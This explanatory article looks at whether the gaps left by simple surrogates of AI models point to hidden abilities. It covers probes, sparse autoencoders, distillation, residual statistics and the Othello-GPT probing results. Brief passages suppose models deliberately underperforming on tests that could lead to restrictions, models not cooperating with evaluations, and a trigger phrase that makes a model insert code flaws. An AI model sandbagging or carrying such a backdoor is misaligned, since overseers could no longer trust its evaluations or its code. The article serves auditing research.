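# Do the Gaps Left by Simple Explanations of AI Models Reveal Hidden Abilities?

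## What is the residual of a simple explanation, and why look there for hidden abilities?

A large language model is a neural network trained on examples to predict text. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write its abilities by hand, and they often discover what it can do only by trying it. Researchers can study such a model by building a *surrogate*, which is something simpler that imitates part of it, such as a set of rules, a smaller network, or a formula that computes one property from the model's internal states. No surrogate of a large model is perfect. The *residual* is whatever the model does or represents that the surrogate fails to reproduce.

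Some of a model's abilities may lie unnoticed in the residual. If so, an auditor could use the failures of simple explanations to help decide where to test next. This proposal has no founding paper, and its parts come from separate work on probing, sparse autoencoders, distillation, surrogate models, comparisons between versions of a model, and alignment audits. Much of that work had other aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. A residual is narrower, since it belongs to one particular surrogate and researchers can measure it.

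Testing for abilities one at a time leaves many untested, which is the practical reason to look for them in the residual. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic completed its *Risk Report* (2026) on the risks from its own models. In the misalignment section, Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect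 a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had a right of veto, though it redacted nothing. If the risk seems low mainly because of what the models cannot do, an ability that everyone has missed makes that conclusion less secure.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The results set no upper limit on the model's capabilities, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to get one from testing alone. The shortage of tasks is only partly to blame. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioral tests can only set a lower limit on an ability unless the model cooperates, and a simple explanation of a model that does not cooperate may leave no gap to find either.

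### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things at every position in the text: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. The list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input is an *activation*, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. (Engineers call the running total to which each layer adds its output the "residual stream". It has nothing to do with residuals in the sense used here.)

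After the last layer the model turns the final activation into one score z for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So we can compare a model with a surrogate by the activations in the middle or the probabilities at the end. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can query the model can at least collect its answers.

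### Five kinds of surrogate

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A probe covers only one property and does not describe the rest of the model.

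*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible outputs, which carry more information than the teacher's final answers.

A rule-based surrogate replaces the network f with explicit rules, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then statements. Researchers were already extracting simple state machines from neural networks in the early 1990s. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) describes a more recent method that works in rounds. An interpretable model g handles the cases it can describe in logical rules, a new network learns the remainder f(x) − g(x), and the procedure repeats on that network. The result is a set of interpretable models and a leftover network for the part that none of them covers.

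A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a direction on and try to label it, for example as "legal language". By mid-2024 they were doing this for models with billions of parameters.

An earlier version of the same model can also serve as the simple explanation. This is usually the version from before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular role or task. Evaluators have already studied the earlier version, so it represents what they expect to see, even though it is no simpler in construction than the later one. Comparing two such versions to find what changed is called *model diffing*.

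### Two forms of residual

A *behavioral* residual is a difference in outputs. For multiple-choice questions, the measure can be as plain as the share of questions on which model and surrogate choose different answers. For next-token probabilities a common choice is KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the model's distribution and q is the surrogate's. It is zero when the two are equal, and it grows quickly when the surrogate gives a low probability to a token that the model favours.

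A *representational* residual is the part of an activation that the surrogate fails to reconstruct. If h is the activation and ĥ is the SAE's approximation of it, the *reconstruction error* is h − ĥ, a vector with both a direction and a size. One form of residual can be large while the other is small, because a small error can change the answer if later layers use its direction, and a large error may change nothing if they don't.

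*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate matches the model it imitates, and it is easy to confuse with how often the surrogate is right. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares two predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It reports 0.917 for a black-box predictor and 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input variable. The 0.017 gap is a difference in accuracy, so it doesn't show how large the residual is. The readable model was trained on the real outcomes, not on the black box's outputs. Two predictors with identical scores can still make their mistakes on different cases, so the behavioral residual can be large even when the accuracy gap is zero.

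*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, gives a general definition that covers most of these cases. A researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions about the model, a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the true one. An explanation e then has an expected error

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

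and the *residual risk* is the lowest L(e) that any explanation in E can reach. All three ingredients are the researcher's choice. If the researcher allows longer rules or asks about different inputs, the residual changes, although the model has stayed exactly as it was.

### Hidden competencies, and the case for searching the residual

A *hidden competency* is an ability or goal-directed behavior that a model has and its evaluators have not identified. A latent capability is something the model can do under the right prompt, or after a little extra training, even if it never does it by default. Finding flaws in encryption software might be one. Goal-directed behavior is a tendency to steer toward some outcome across varied situations, for example by giving poor answers on any test whose result might lead to restrictions. One clear success, with luck ruled out, is enough to establish a capability,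 but establishing a goal requires a pattern of choices, and ordinary errors can produce a similar pattern.

The argument for looking in the residual starts with a surrogate that accounts for most of what a model does. The model must still be better than the surrogate at something, or people would save money by using the surrogate. Whatever makes the model better must lie in what the surrogate misses. Evaluators also tend to write tests for abilities they can already describe, and those are the abilities the surrogate's rules are most likely to cover. An auditor with only a week might therefore start with the cases the rules get wrong.

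Most of this is close to true by definition, but the step about evaluators is doubtful. People can know about an ability that no set of rules captures. Nobody has rules that write passable sonnets, yet everyone knows that language models write them. Evaluators can also miss behavior that follows a very simple rule. A model could insert a flaw in code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and do so for years without an evaluator finding out.

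### Three versions of the claim

The *strong* version is that a gap between a model and its surrogate marks a hidden competence. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) presents this intuition most openly, in an argument by contradiction. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written if-then program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules cannot describe everything, and the valuable part must be what they leave out.

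The argument is weakest where it draws a principle from history. Expert systems show that people failed to write enough good rules, but they don't show that no set of rules would work. Cheng replies that skilled judgment depends on many variables that continuously affect one another, so discrete rules have the wrong structure for it, however many there are. Yet a large enough set of rules can approximate many continuous functions as closely as one likes, so the obstacle again seems to be the number of rules. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This result weakens the strong version more than it supports it. If every simple surrogate leaves a gap, finding one is not evidence of anything in particular, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the failures fall on valuable abilities or on trivia.

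The *moderate* version asks for less: a *structured* residual, one that an auditor can predict on new data from some property of the input or the activations, is a better place to search than a random one. Psychology supplies the nearest precedent. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) deals with simple theories of human choice, in this case moral decisions, and with how to improve them by studying their errors. If y is a person's response, f(x) the true pattern behind such responses and g(x) the theory's prediction, then on average

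(y − g(x))² = (f(x) − g(x))² + noise variance

so the largest raw errors may be mostly noise. The remedy is to train a flexible model on a great deal of data and criticise the theory against that model's predictions, which are smoother than the responses themselves. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) takes up the same logic and treats the gap between a flexible model and a readable theory as a map of where the theory has most to gain. An auditor of an AI system is in a better position than the psychologist in one respect, since the flexible model is the object of study and its probabilities are there to be read without sampling noise.

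*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) shows what a structured residual looks like. Its method uses a language model to propose formulas for what a simple statistical predictor misses. In one biochemical case, the predictor guessed too low when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both plentiful, a condition researchers can state and then check in the laboratory. The method keeps a formula only if it predicts the residual because, according to the paper, fluent explanations are easy to produce.

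On the *sceptical* version, a gap is mostly evidence about the surrogate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a high residual risk as a sign of misspecification, meaning that the researcher allowed only explanations of the wrong form. A large residual can also come from nothing more than a bug. During the development of *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a programming error reversed the sign of a surrogate's predictions, and it scored worse than a constant guess at the average. The explained part is open to doubt too. *The Dead Salmons* trained a simple sentiment probe on a language network with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and the probe still did better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing. Several incompatible explanations also often fit a model equally well. Each may leave a different residual,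 and then it is unclear which one an auditor should search.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and a rule-based surrogate picks the same answer on 850 of them. The residual is the other 150 questions, or 15%. That total doesn't show why the answers differ. The rules may be crude, the model may be close to undecided on many questions, or the model may be able to do something that the rules cannot.

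The auditor then sorts the questions by type. Of the 150 disagreements, 60 are on questions about converting dates between calendars, although the set has only 100 such questions. If the disagreements were spread at random, we would expect about 15 on these questions, and more than 25 would be rare.

| Type of question | Questions | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar conversion | 100 | 60 | 60% |
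| Everything else | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a describable property. In this slice, the calendar questions, the model and the surrogate disagree six times as often as elsewhere. Something about calendar questions causes this, since general crudeness in the rules would not by itself produce such a difference. The auditor can write new calendar questions to test whether the pattern holds, allowing for how many other slices were checked first and showed nothing. The concentration also saves labour. A hundred questions picked at random would yield around 15 disagreements with assorted causes, while the hundred calendar questions yield 60 that probably share one cause. A smaller residual can even be a better lead. If a finer surrogate agreed with the model on 950 questions and all 50 disagreements were in the calendar slice, the residual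 would be a third as large but would point to that slice more clearly.

The auditor still has to check whether the model or the surrogate was right. If the model is correct on 55 of the 60 and the surrogate on two, the model has an ability to convert dates that the rules lack. If the surrogate is correct on most of them, the model either has a systematic fault or is underperforming on purpose. If the evaluators already had a calendar test on file, the ability is real but was never hidden. The other 90 disagreements are spread thinly over everything else. An ability could be among them too, but its cases would share no property that anyone has thought to sort by.

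## What else leaves a gap, and how can the causes be separated?

When disagreements cluster on one kind of question, like the calendar questions in the example above, that shows something about those questions matters, but it doesn't show that the model can convert dates. A fault in the surrogate's training or a bug in the script that reads the answers could produce the same cluster. We can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing how the residual changes.

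### Five ordinary causes and a check for each

Software often picks a language model's words at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and no surrogate can predict which answer a given run will produce. The auditor can measure this variation by asking every question twice. Suppose the two answers differ on 60 of the 1,000 questions. Even a surrogate that always gave the model's most probable answer would then disagree with a single run on, on average, between 30 and 60 of the 1,000 questions. Those disagreements would be a sizeable part of a residual of 150, and they reflect no ability. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can avoid the problem by comparing the surrogate's answers with the model's most probable answers.

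Chance also affects the surrogate's training, which usually starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order. Researchers can retrain the surrogate with another *seed*, the number that fixes these random choices, to see which disagreements came from one unlucky run. Disagreements that appear with every seed could still come from a mistake that all the runs share, such as stopping the training too early.

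The surrogate may be too small. A list of 20 rules could run out before it covers calendars, so one test is to allow 200. If the gap then closes, rules can express what the model was doing, but more than 20 are needed. The ability may still be real, and the extra 180 rules may be the first readable description of it.

If more capacity doesn't help, the surrogate may have the wrong form. A linear formula cannot represent "exactly one of these two conditions holds", however many examples it trains on, while a decision tree can represent it with only two levels of branches.

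The last of the five causes is the data. A surrogate that saw only three calendar questions in training had little chance to learn how the model handles them, and one that saw only Gregorian dates may fail on Hebrew ones. Training the surrogate on more examples of the right type shows whether a lack of data caused the gap. Faulty measurement also belongs in this category. For example, a script that misreads dates written with the day before the month would produce a gap in the same place the auditor found one.

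| Possible cause | What to change | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the model | Ask each question several times | The model also disagrees with itself on these questions |
| Poor training of the surrogate | Retrain with other seeds | Many disagreements move to other questions |
| Too little capacity | Enlarge the surrogate | The gap shrinks as the surrogate grows |
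| Wrong kind of surrogate | Change its form | The gap shrinks, although enlarging the old form did little |
| Too little or unsuitable data | Add examples of the affected type, check the recording | The gap shrinks with the same surrogate |

The checks overlap in practice. A larger surrogate usually needs more data, so one that gets worse after the auditor enlarges it may only be short of examples. Running every check on the list also won't always bring the residual down to zero, since students often fail to match their teachers even when both are the same size.

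Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, describe two imaginary cases that show how alike the causes can look. In one, a classifier is right 95% of the time but keeps failing on one small subgroup, even after retraining. The subgroup might have unreliable labels, it might differ from the training data, some unrecorded circumstance might matter, or the classifier might have merged cases that it needed to keep apart. In the other, errors rise steadily after someone replaces a sensor and persist until an engineer corrects the new sensor's offset, so a regular residual can come from the measuring equipment. They recommend looking for an observation on which the competing explanations predict different results, such as independently checked labels for the subgroup, and accepting "not determined" as an answer until there is one.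 The paper reports no experiments, so how well the procedure works is unknown.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general framework that helps organize these causes. It includes a set of questions μ, a set of admissible explanations E and an error measure D. For a linear probe, E is the set of linear classifiers, the questions are about some property of each input, and D counts wrong answers. For a *circuit*, a small part of the network that supposedly does a particular job by itself, the questions are about what the network outputs when the researcher switches off everything else, and D can be the KL divergence between that output and the full network's output.

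The paper then separates four failure modes. *Estimation error* is variation between seeds, datasets and settings, together with missing statistical corrections. *Misspecification* means even the best surrogate in E fits badly, so the residual risk stays high. *Non-identifiability* means several incompatible surrogates fit equally well. *Mismatch* means the quantity measured doesn't match the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from a network and concludes that the network computes it. An auditor who measures disagreement and reports an ability makes the same kind of mistake.

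Other seeds and more data reduce estimation error, and a larger or different surrogate addresses misspecification. Neither helps with non-identifiability, which the paper illustrates with a small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that keeps only A reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only B. Each has a residual of zero but leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission shows only when a researcher intervenes on the network. If she forces B to 1, the output is always 1, but the explanation that keeps only A still predicts X, so it now has a residual whenever X is 0.

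### Why a gap needs a null model

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the usual analysis of the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

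The AI equivalent is the paper's film-review experiment, whose random network was a version of BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. Besides training the probe, the paper compared the network's activations with whether each review was positive or negative, layer by layer and direction by direction. Some directions passed the conventional threshold for significance, but none would after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's better-than-chance score is harder to dismiss, and a larger experiment investigated it using 1,000 sentences and 100 copies of BERT, each with different random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. Later layers came closer to a significant difference from the random copies, but no layer reached one.

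A random network can do this because much of the information is already in the words. "Dreadful" suggests a bad review, and random layers scramble that clue without destroying it. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment used a small model called Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial lists of numbers for the tokens already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, and the trained layers ended up accounting for clearly more than the random ones.

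A *null model* is a comparison system that is known to lack the thing sought, like these random copies. With B null models, the paper computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

and a small p means that the real model's score would be unusual for a system without the mechanism. Twenty null models are enough to reach p = 0.048, and a hundred can reach 0.0099.

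Residuals need the same treatment. Suppose the auditor has an earlier version of the model that cannot convert dates and fits the same kind of rules to it. If those rules also disagree with the earlier version on about 60 of the 100 calendar questions, then the rules leave a gap of that size whether or not the model can convert dates. A model that lacks the ability can even leave a larger gap. If it guessed at random among four options, it would disagree with any surrogate on about 75 of the 100 questions.

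The null model determines what the comparison can show. A network with random weights has no learned abilities, so beating it is a low bar, as the paper itself says. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the effect depends on that block. Using a partly trained version of the model tests whether the effect appeared late in training, which is closer to what an auditor of a new model wants to know.

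### How much of the gap could any surrogate close?

Some of the residual may be beyond the reach of every surrogate. Economists have the same difficulty with theories of human behavior, because people are not perfectly predictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise from its past movements, and dismal for predicting the motion of the Earth. They define a theory's *completeness* as

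(baseline error − surrogate error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

where the baseline is some naive rule, such as guessing at random. Suppose guessing gives an error of 0.50, the surrogate 0.20, and the best possible predictor 0.10. The surrogate has removed 0.30 of the 0.40 that anyone could remove, so it is 0.30/0.40 = 75% complete. Half of its remaining error is noise, and only the other half could contain an overlooked ability.

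The raw size of an error can be misleading. In one application, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38. The best theory of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so much regular behavior remained for a better theory to explain.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error by building a lookup table that records the best prediction for each distinct input and testing it on fresh data. This works only with many observations of every input. Economists may have trouble getting that many, but a researcher can send a language model the same prompt a hundred times.

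Completeness also depends on which features the predictor may use. Suppose a surrogate uses only the topic and length of each question. If it is 95% complete for those two features and still makes many errors, better rules about topic and length will hardly help, and the auditor should give the surrogate more of the text. If it is 40% complete, those two features could support much better predictions than the surrogate now makes.

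*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) observes that machine-learning methods generally reach high completeness because they are flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, which indicates how much a theory rules out. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) summarises it, one generates artificial datasets and checks how well the theory can fit them. A surrogate that could have fitted almost any behavior will leave a small residual, but an auditor learns little about this particular model from that success. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) raises the related problem that the usual score considers only a theory's best-fitting settings. Its alternative also counts the other settings, so a theory gets a lower score if most of its settings predict poorly.

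### How much of a network's success does a linear classifier account for?

Completeness works with total errors, so it cannot show whether the surrogate and the model succeed on the same inputs. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, developed a measure that can. Let Y be the correct answers, F the network's answers and L those of a linear classifier. The *mutual information* I(F;Y) is the number of bits that the network's answers give about the correct ones. I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits they still give to someone who already has the linear classifier's answers. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for is then

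μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

If F adds nothing to L for predicting Y, the second term is zero and the linear classifier accounts for everything. Otherwise, the second term measures information about the correct answers that the linear classifier lacks, which is close to what someone looking for unexplained abilities wants to measure.

Nakkiran and colleagues used this to follow image classifiers through training. In one task, a network had to separate the first five categories of a standard image collection from the last five. When the network first did as well as a linear classifier, early in training, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of its success. Their null model, a classifier that was equally informative about the correct answers but made its mistakes at random, accounted for 31%. So the network had learned something specifically like a linear rule, although a classifier of the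 same quality with random mistakes would have produced nearly two fifths of the apparent explanation. Later in training, the network kept the linear part and added more complex patterns. They also used a six-layer network as a simple explanation of an 18-layer one. When the 18-layer network first did as well as the six-layer one, the six-layer network accounted for 72% of its success, compared with 40% for the corresponding null model.

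The measure is less useful for a very capable model. If the model is always right, μ equals I(L;Y), which depends only on how informative the surrogate is. Suppose a flawless model answers balanced yes-or-no questions, and the surrogate is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question. The surrogate then accounts for 0.28 of the model's 1 bit, whether it follows a rule the model also uses or errs at random. The comparison with a null model is therefore informative only where the model makes mistakes. The measure also requires the correct answers, which an auditor may not have for an ability that nobody has thought of.

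### Testing a residual for structure

None of these figures shows whether the residual follows a pattern. To find out, the auditor can record whether the model and surrogate disagreed on each question, train a second model, the tester, to predict these disagreements on half of the questions, and score it on the other half. If the tester beats a constant guess on the second half by more than chance would allow, the residual follows a pattern.

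In the calendar example, a constant guess of 15% for every question has a mean squared error of 0.1275. A tester that predicts 60% for calendar questions and 10% for the rest would have an error of 0.105, an improvement of about 18%. The auditor can then shuffle which questions are recorded as disagreements and repeat the whole procedure. If the improvement doesn't disappear, the test is faulty. The second half of the data is essential because a flexible tester can find patterns in pure noise, and this becomes more likely as it tries more slices.

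Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, fit a linear model, train a flexible method on what the model leaves unexplained (the residual), and compare the result with what the same method achieves on simulated noise. They tried this on data from 442 diabetes patients, where a linear model predicted the course of the disease from ten measurements, and tested whether the residual depended on squares and products of those measurements. A standard test that used all these terms at once gave a p-value of about 10%, which most researchers would read as no clear evidence. On the same residual, a combination of 100 testers, which varied in how strongly they favoured a few important terms, gave a p-value below 1%.

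*Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) describes a method that learns the pattern on one part of the data and tests for it on another. *SPARK* (2026) extends the approach to black-box learning procedures.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned the same idea into an audit. Their method searches for groups of people on whom a classifier errs systematically, corrects the classifier, and repeats the search with fresh data each time. In trials that included recognising gender from photographs, it improved accuracy for minority groups without being given group labels. It also worked better with image features from a separately trained network than with the classifier's own features. Searching a model's residual using only the model's own activations may therefore miss some errors, since a network may not clearly represent the distinctions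 on which it fails.

A tester can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) examined a classic check that compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The models had the right form, but the fitting method deliberately pulled their estimates toward zero, a common precaution against overfitting. The check should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so 92% to 100% of the time because the fitting method had put a pattern into the residual. The paper's corrected version avoids this, but when the true relationship was curved, it detected the problem in only about 6% to 9% of datasets, barely above its false-alarm rate. A test that predicts the residual from the input variables detected the problem in 71% of datasets when the curve was moderate and in all of them when it was stronger.

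### A surrogate whose residual looks like noise

The dependence on the tester goes deeper than the choice of statistical method. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a theorem that later authors call the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Let g be the model, simplified to a function that gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and let 𝓕 be any fixed class of tests, such as all decision trees with at most ten branches. Each test f also gives every input a number between −1 and 1. Then for any tolerance ε there is a surrogate h such that

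|E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in 𝓕

where E is the average over inputs. In words, no test in the class correlates with the residual by more than ε. The surrogate is also simple relative to the tests, because one can assemble it from at most about 1/ε² of them.

The proof is a recipe. Start with h = 0 everywhere. Look for a test, or the negative of a test, whose correlation with the residual is above ε. If there is one, add ε times that test to h, and look again. Each addition lowers the average squared residual by

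2ε · E[f · (g − h)] − ε² · E[f²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε²

The average squared residual is at most 1 at the start and cannot go below 0, so the search must end within 1/ε² rounds, which is 100 rounds for ε = 0.1. (A slightly longer version of the argument keeps h between −1 and 1.) Each round runs a structure test like those above, then moves the structure it finds into the surrogate. Kim and colleagues note the similarity to their own algorithm, and Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that the lemma's condition is exactly what fairness researchers call multiaccuracy.

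The lemma does not guarantee that h will be accurate. If g is a long, fixed list of coin flips, +1 or −1 for each input, the best a small surrogate h can do is answer 0 everywhere. Its residual is large on every input, but no test from a limited class can distinguish the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

Rare abilities can also go undetected. If a test picks out a slice, the condition limits the slice's share of all inputs multiplied by its average residual to at most ε. With ε = 0.01, a slice with 10% of the inputs can have an average residual of at most 0.1, but a slice with one input in a thousand can have any residual. An auditor who suspects rare behavior therefore has to collect more inputs of that type or use a much smaller ε, which requires many more rounds.

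Trevisan and colleagues show that, in general, the surrogate h cannot be noticeably simpler than the tests it has to withstand. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) avoids this limit by letting the surrogate's size depend on the model, and *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) extends the result. Some surrogates can therefore withstand tests far more complex than themselves. However, the guaranteed upper limit on their size is astronomical, so an auditor cannot use the result directly.

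Whether part of a model's behavior counts as "unexplained" depends on the surrogates used to explain it and the tests applied to the residual. A richer class of surrogates may explain what a simpler class left over, and a residual that looks like noise under one class of tests may show a clear pattern under another. An audit that finds no structure may therefore have missed structure that other tests would detect.

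The search can still use the size of the residual, which may follow a pattern, because the lemma concerns only the residual's direction. Suppose the rules contain nothing about calendars, and the surrogate gives even odds on every yes-or-no question about converted dates. A tester that also lacks calendar information can't distinguish the model's answers to these questions from coin flips. But it can still learn that the residual is large on calendar questions and small elsewhere, which shows the auditor where to look. If the auditor then adds a table of converted dates to the tests, the model's answers may turn out to match the table.

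## What does it mean when a linear probe fails?

A linear probe is a simple surrogate, so its failures seem easy to interpret. If it cannot find a property in a model's activations, the model either lacks the information or stores it in a more complicated way. In the best-known case, researchers concluded that the model stored the information in a more complicated way, which was only partly right.

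To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activation h at one layer for each, and labels each activation with the property of interest. The probe is then

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax is the formula from earlier that turns scores into probabilities. W holds one direction for each possible answer, and an answer's score depends on how far h points in its direction. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the model alone. The researcher scores the probe on new activations, by accuracy or, for yes-or-no properties, by AUC. The cases it gets wrong are the residual. A nonlinear probe usually adds one hidden layer between h and the answer, which lets it combine directions, for example by counting one only when another is also present.

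### What a high score leaves open

Success is ambiguous too, because a probe can learn a task by itself. An activation usually contains enough information to identify the word it came from, so a flexible probe can memorise which words are nouns even if the model makes no such distinction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a *control task*. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on these meaningless labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for ELMo, a language network from 2018:

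| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, but the large nonlinear one could memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

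Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels, because a representation that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so that anything the probe has to memorise adds to the count.

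Researchers still use control tasks, designed around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Transplanting activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To account for this, the control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

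### Why a probe can score badly

A linear probe can score poorly for at least four reasons. The layer may not contain the information. It may contain the information in a form that no linear probe can extract. The researcher may have chosen labels for the wrong property, while the model stores a closely related one. Or the training examples may have been unsuitable, so the probe learned a direction that works only on them.

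The usual next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations and labels. If it does no better, the activations are more likely to lack the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks on symbol-tracking tasks. A linear probe scored 0.560 on one property and a nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear formulas had not caused the low score. If the nonlinear probe does much better, the activations contain the information, but the labels may still be wrong.

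### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network was not given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

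They then tried to read the board from the activations, using a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than 26.7% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Their error on the random network was 25.4%, so their extra flexibility did not account for the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

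To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the new board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked about as well for boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

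A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe could recover almost the whole board.

| Year | Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
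|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| 2022 | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| 2023 | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| 2023 | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The relabeling works because the players alternate. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's, so the direction for "mine" gives no information about colour on average. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining that direction with whose turn it is, but a linear one cannot. The size of the error fits this account. About 53% of squares were empty in the original data, so a probe that identified these perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, close to what both studies found.

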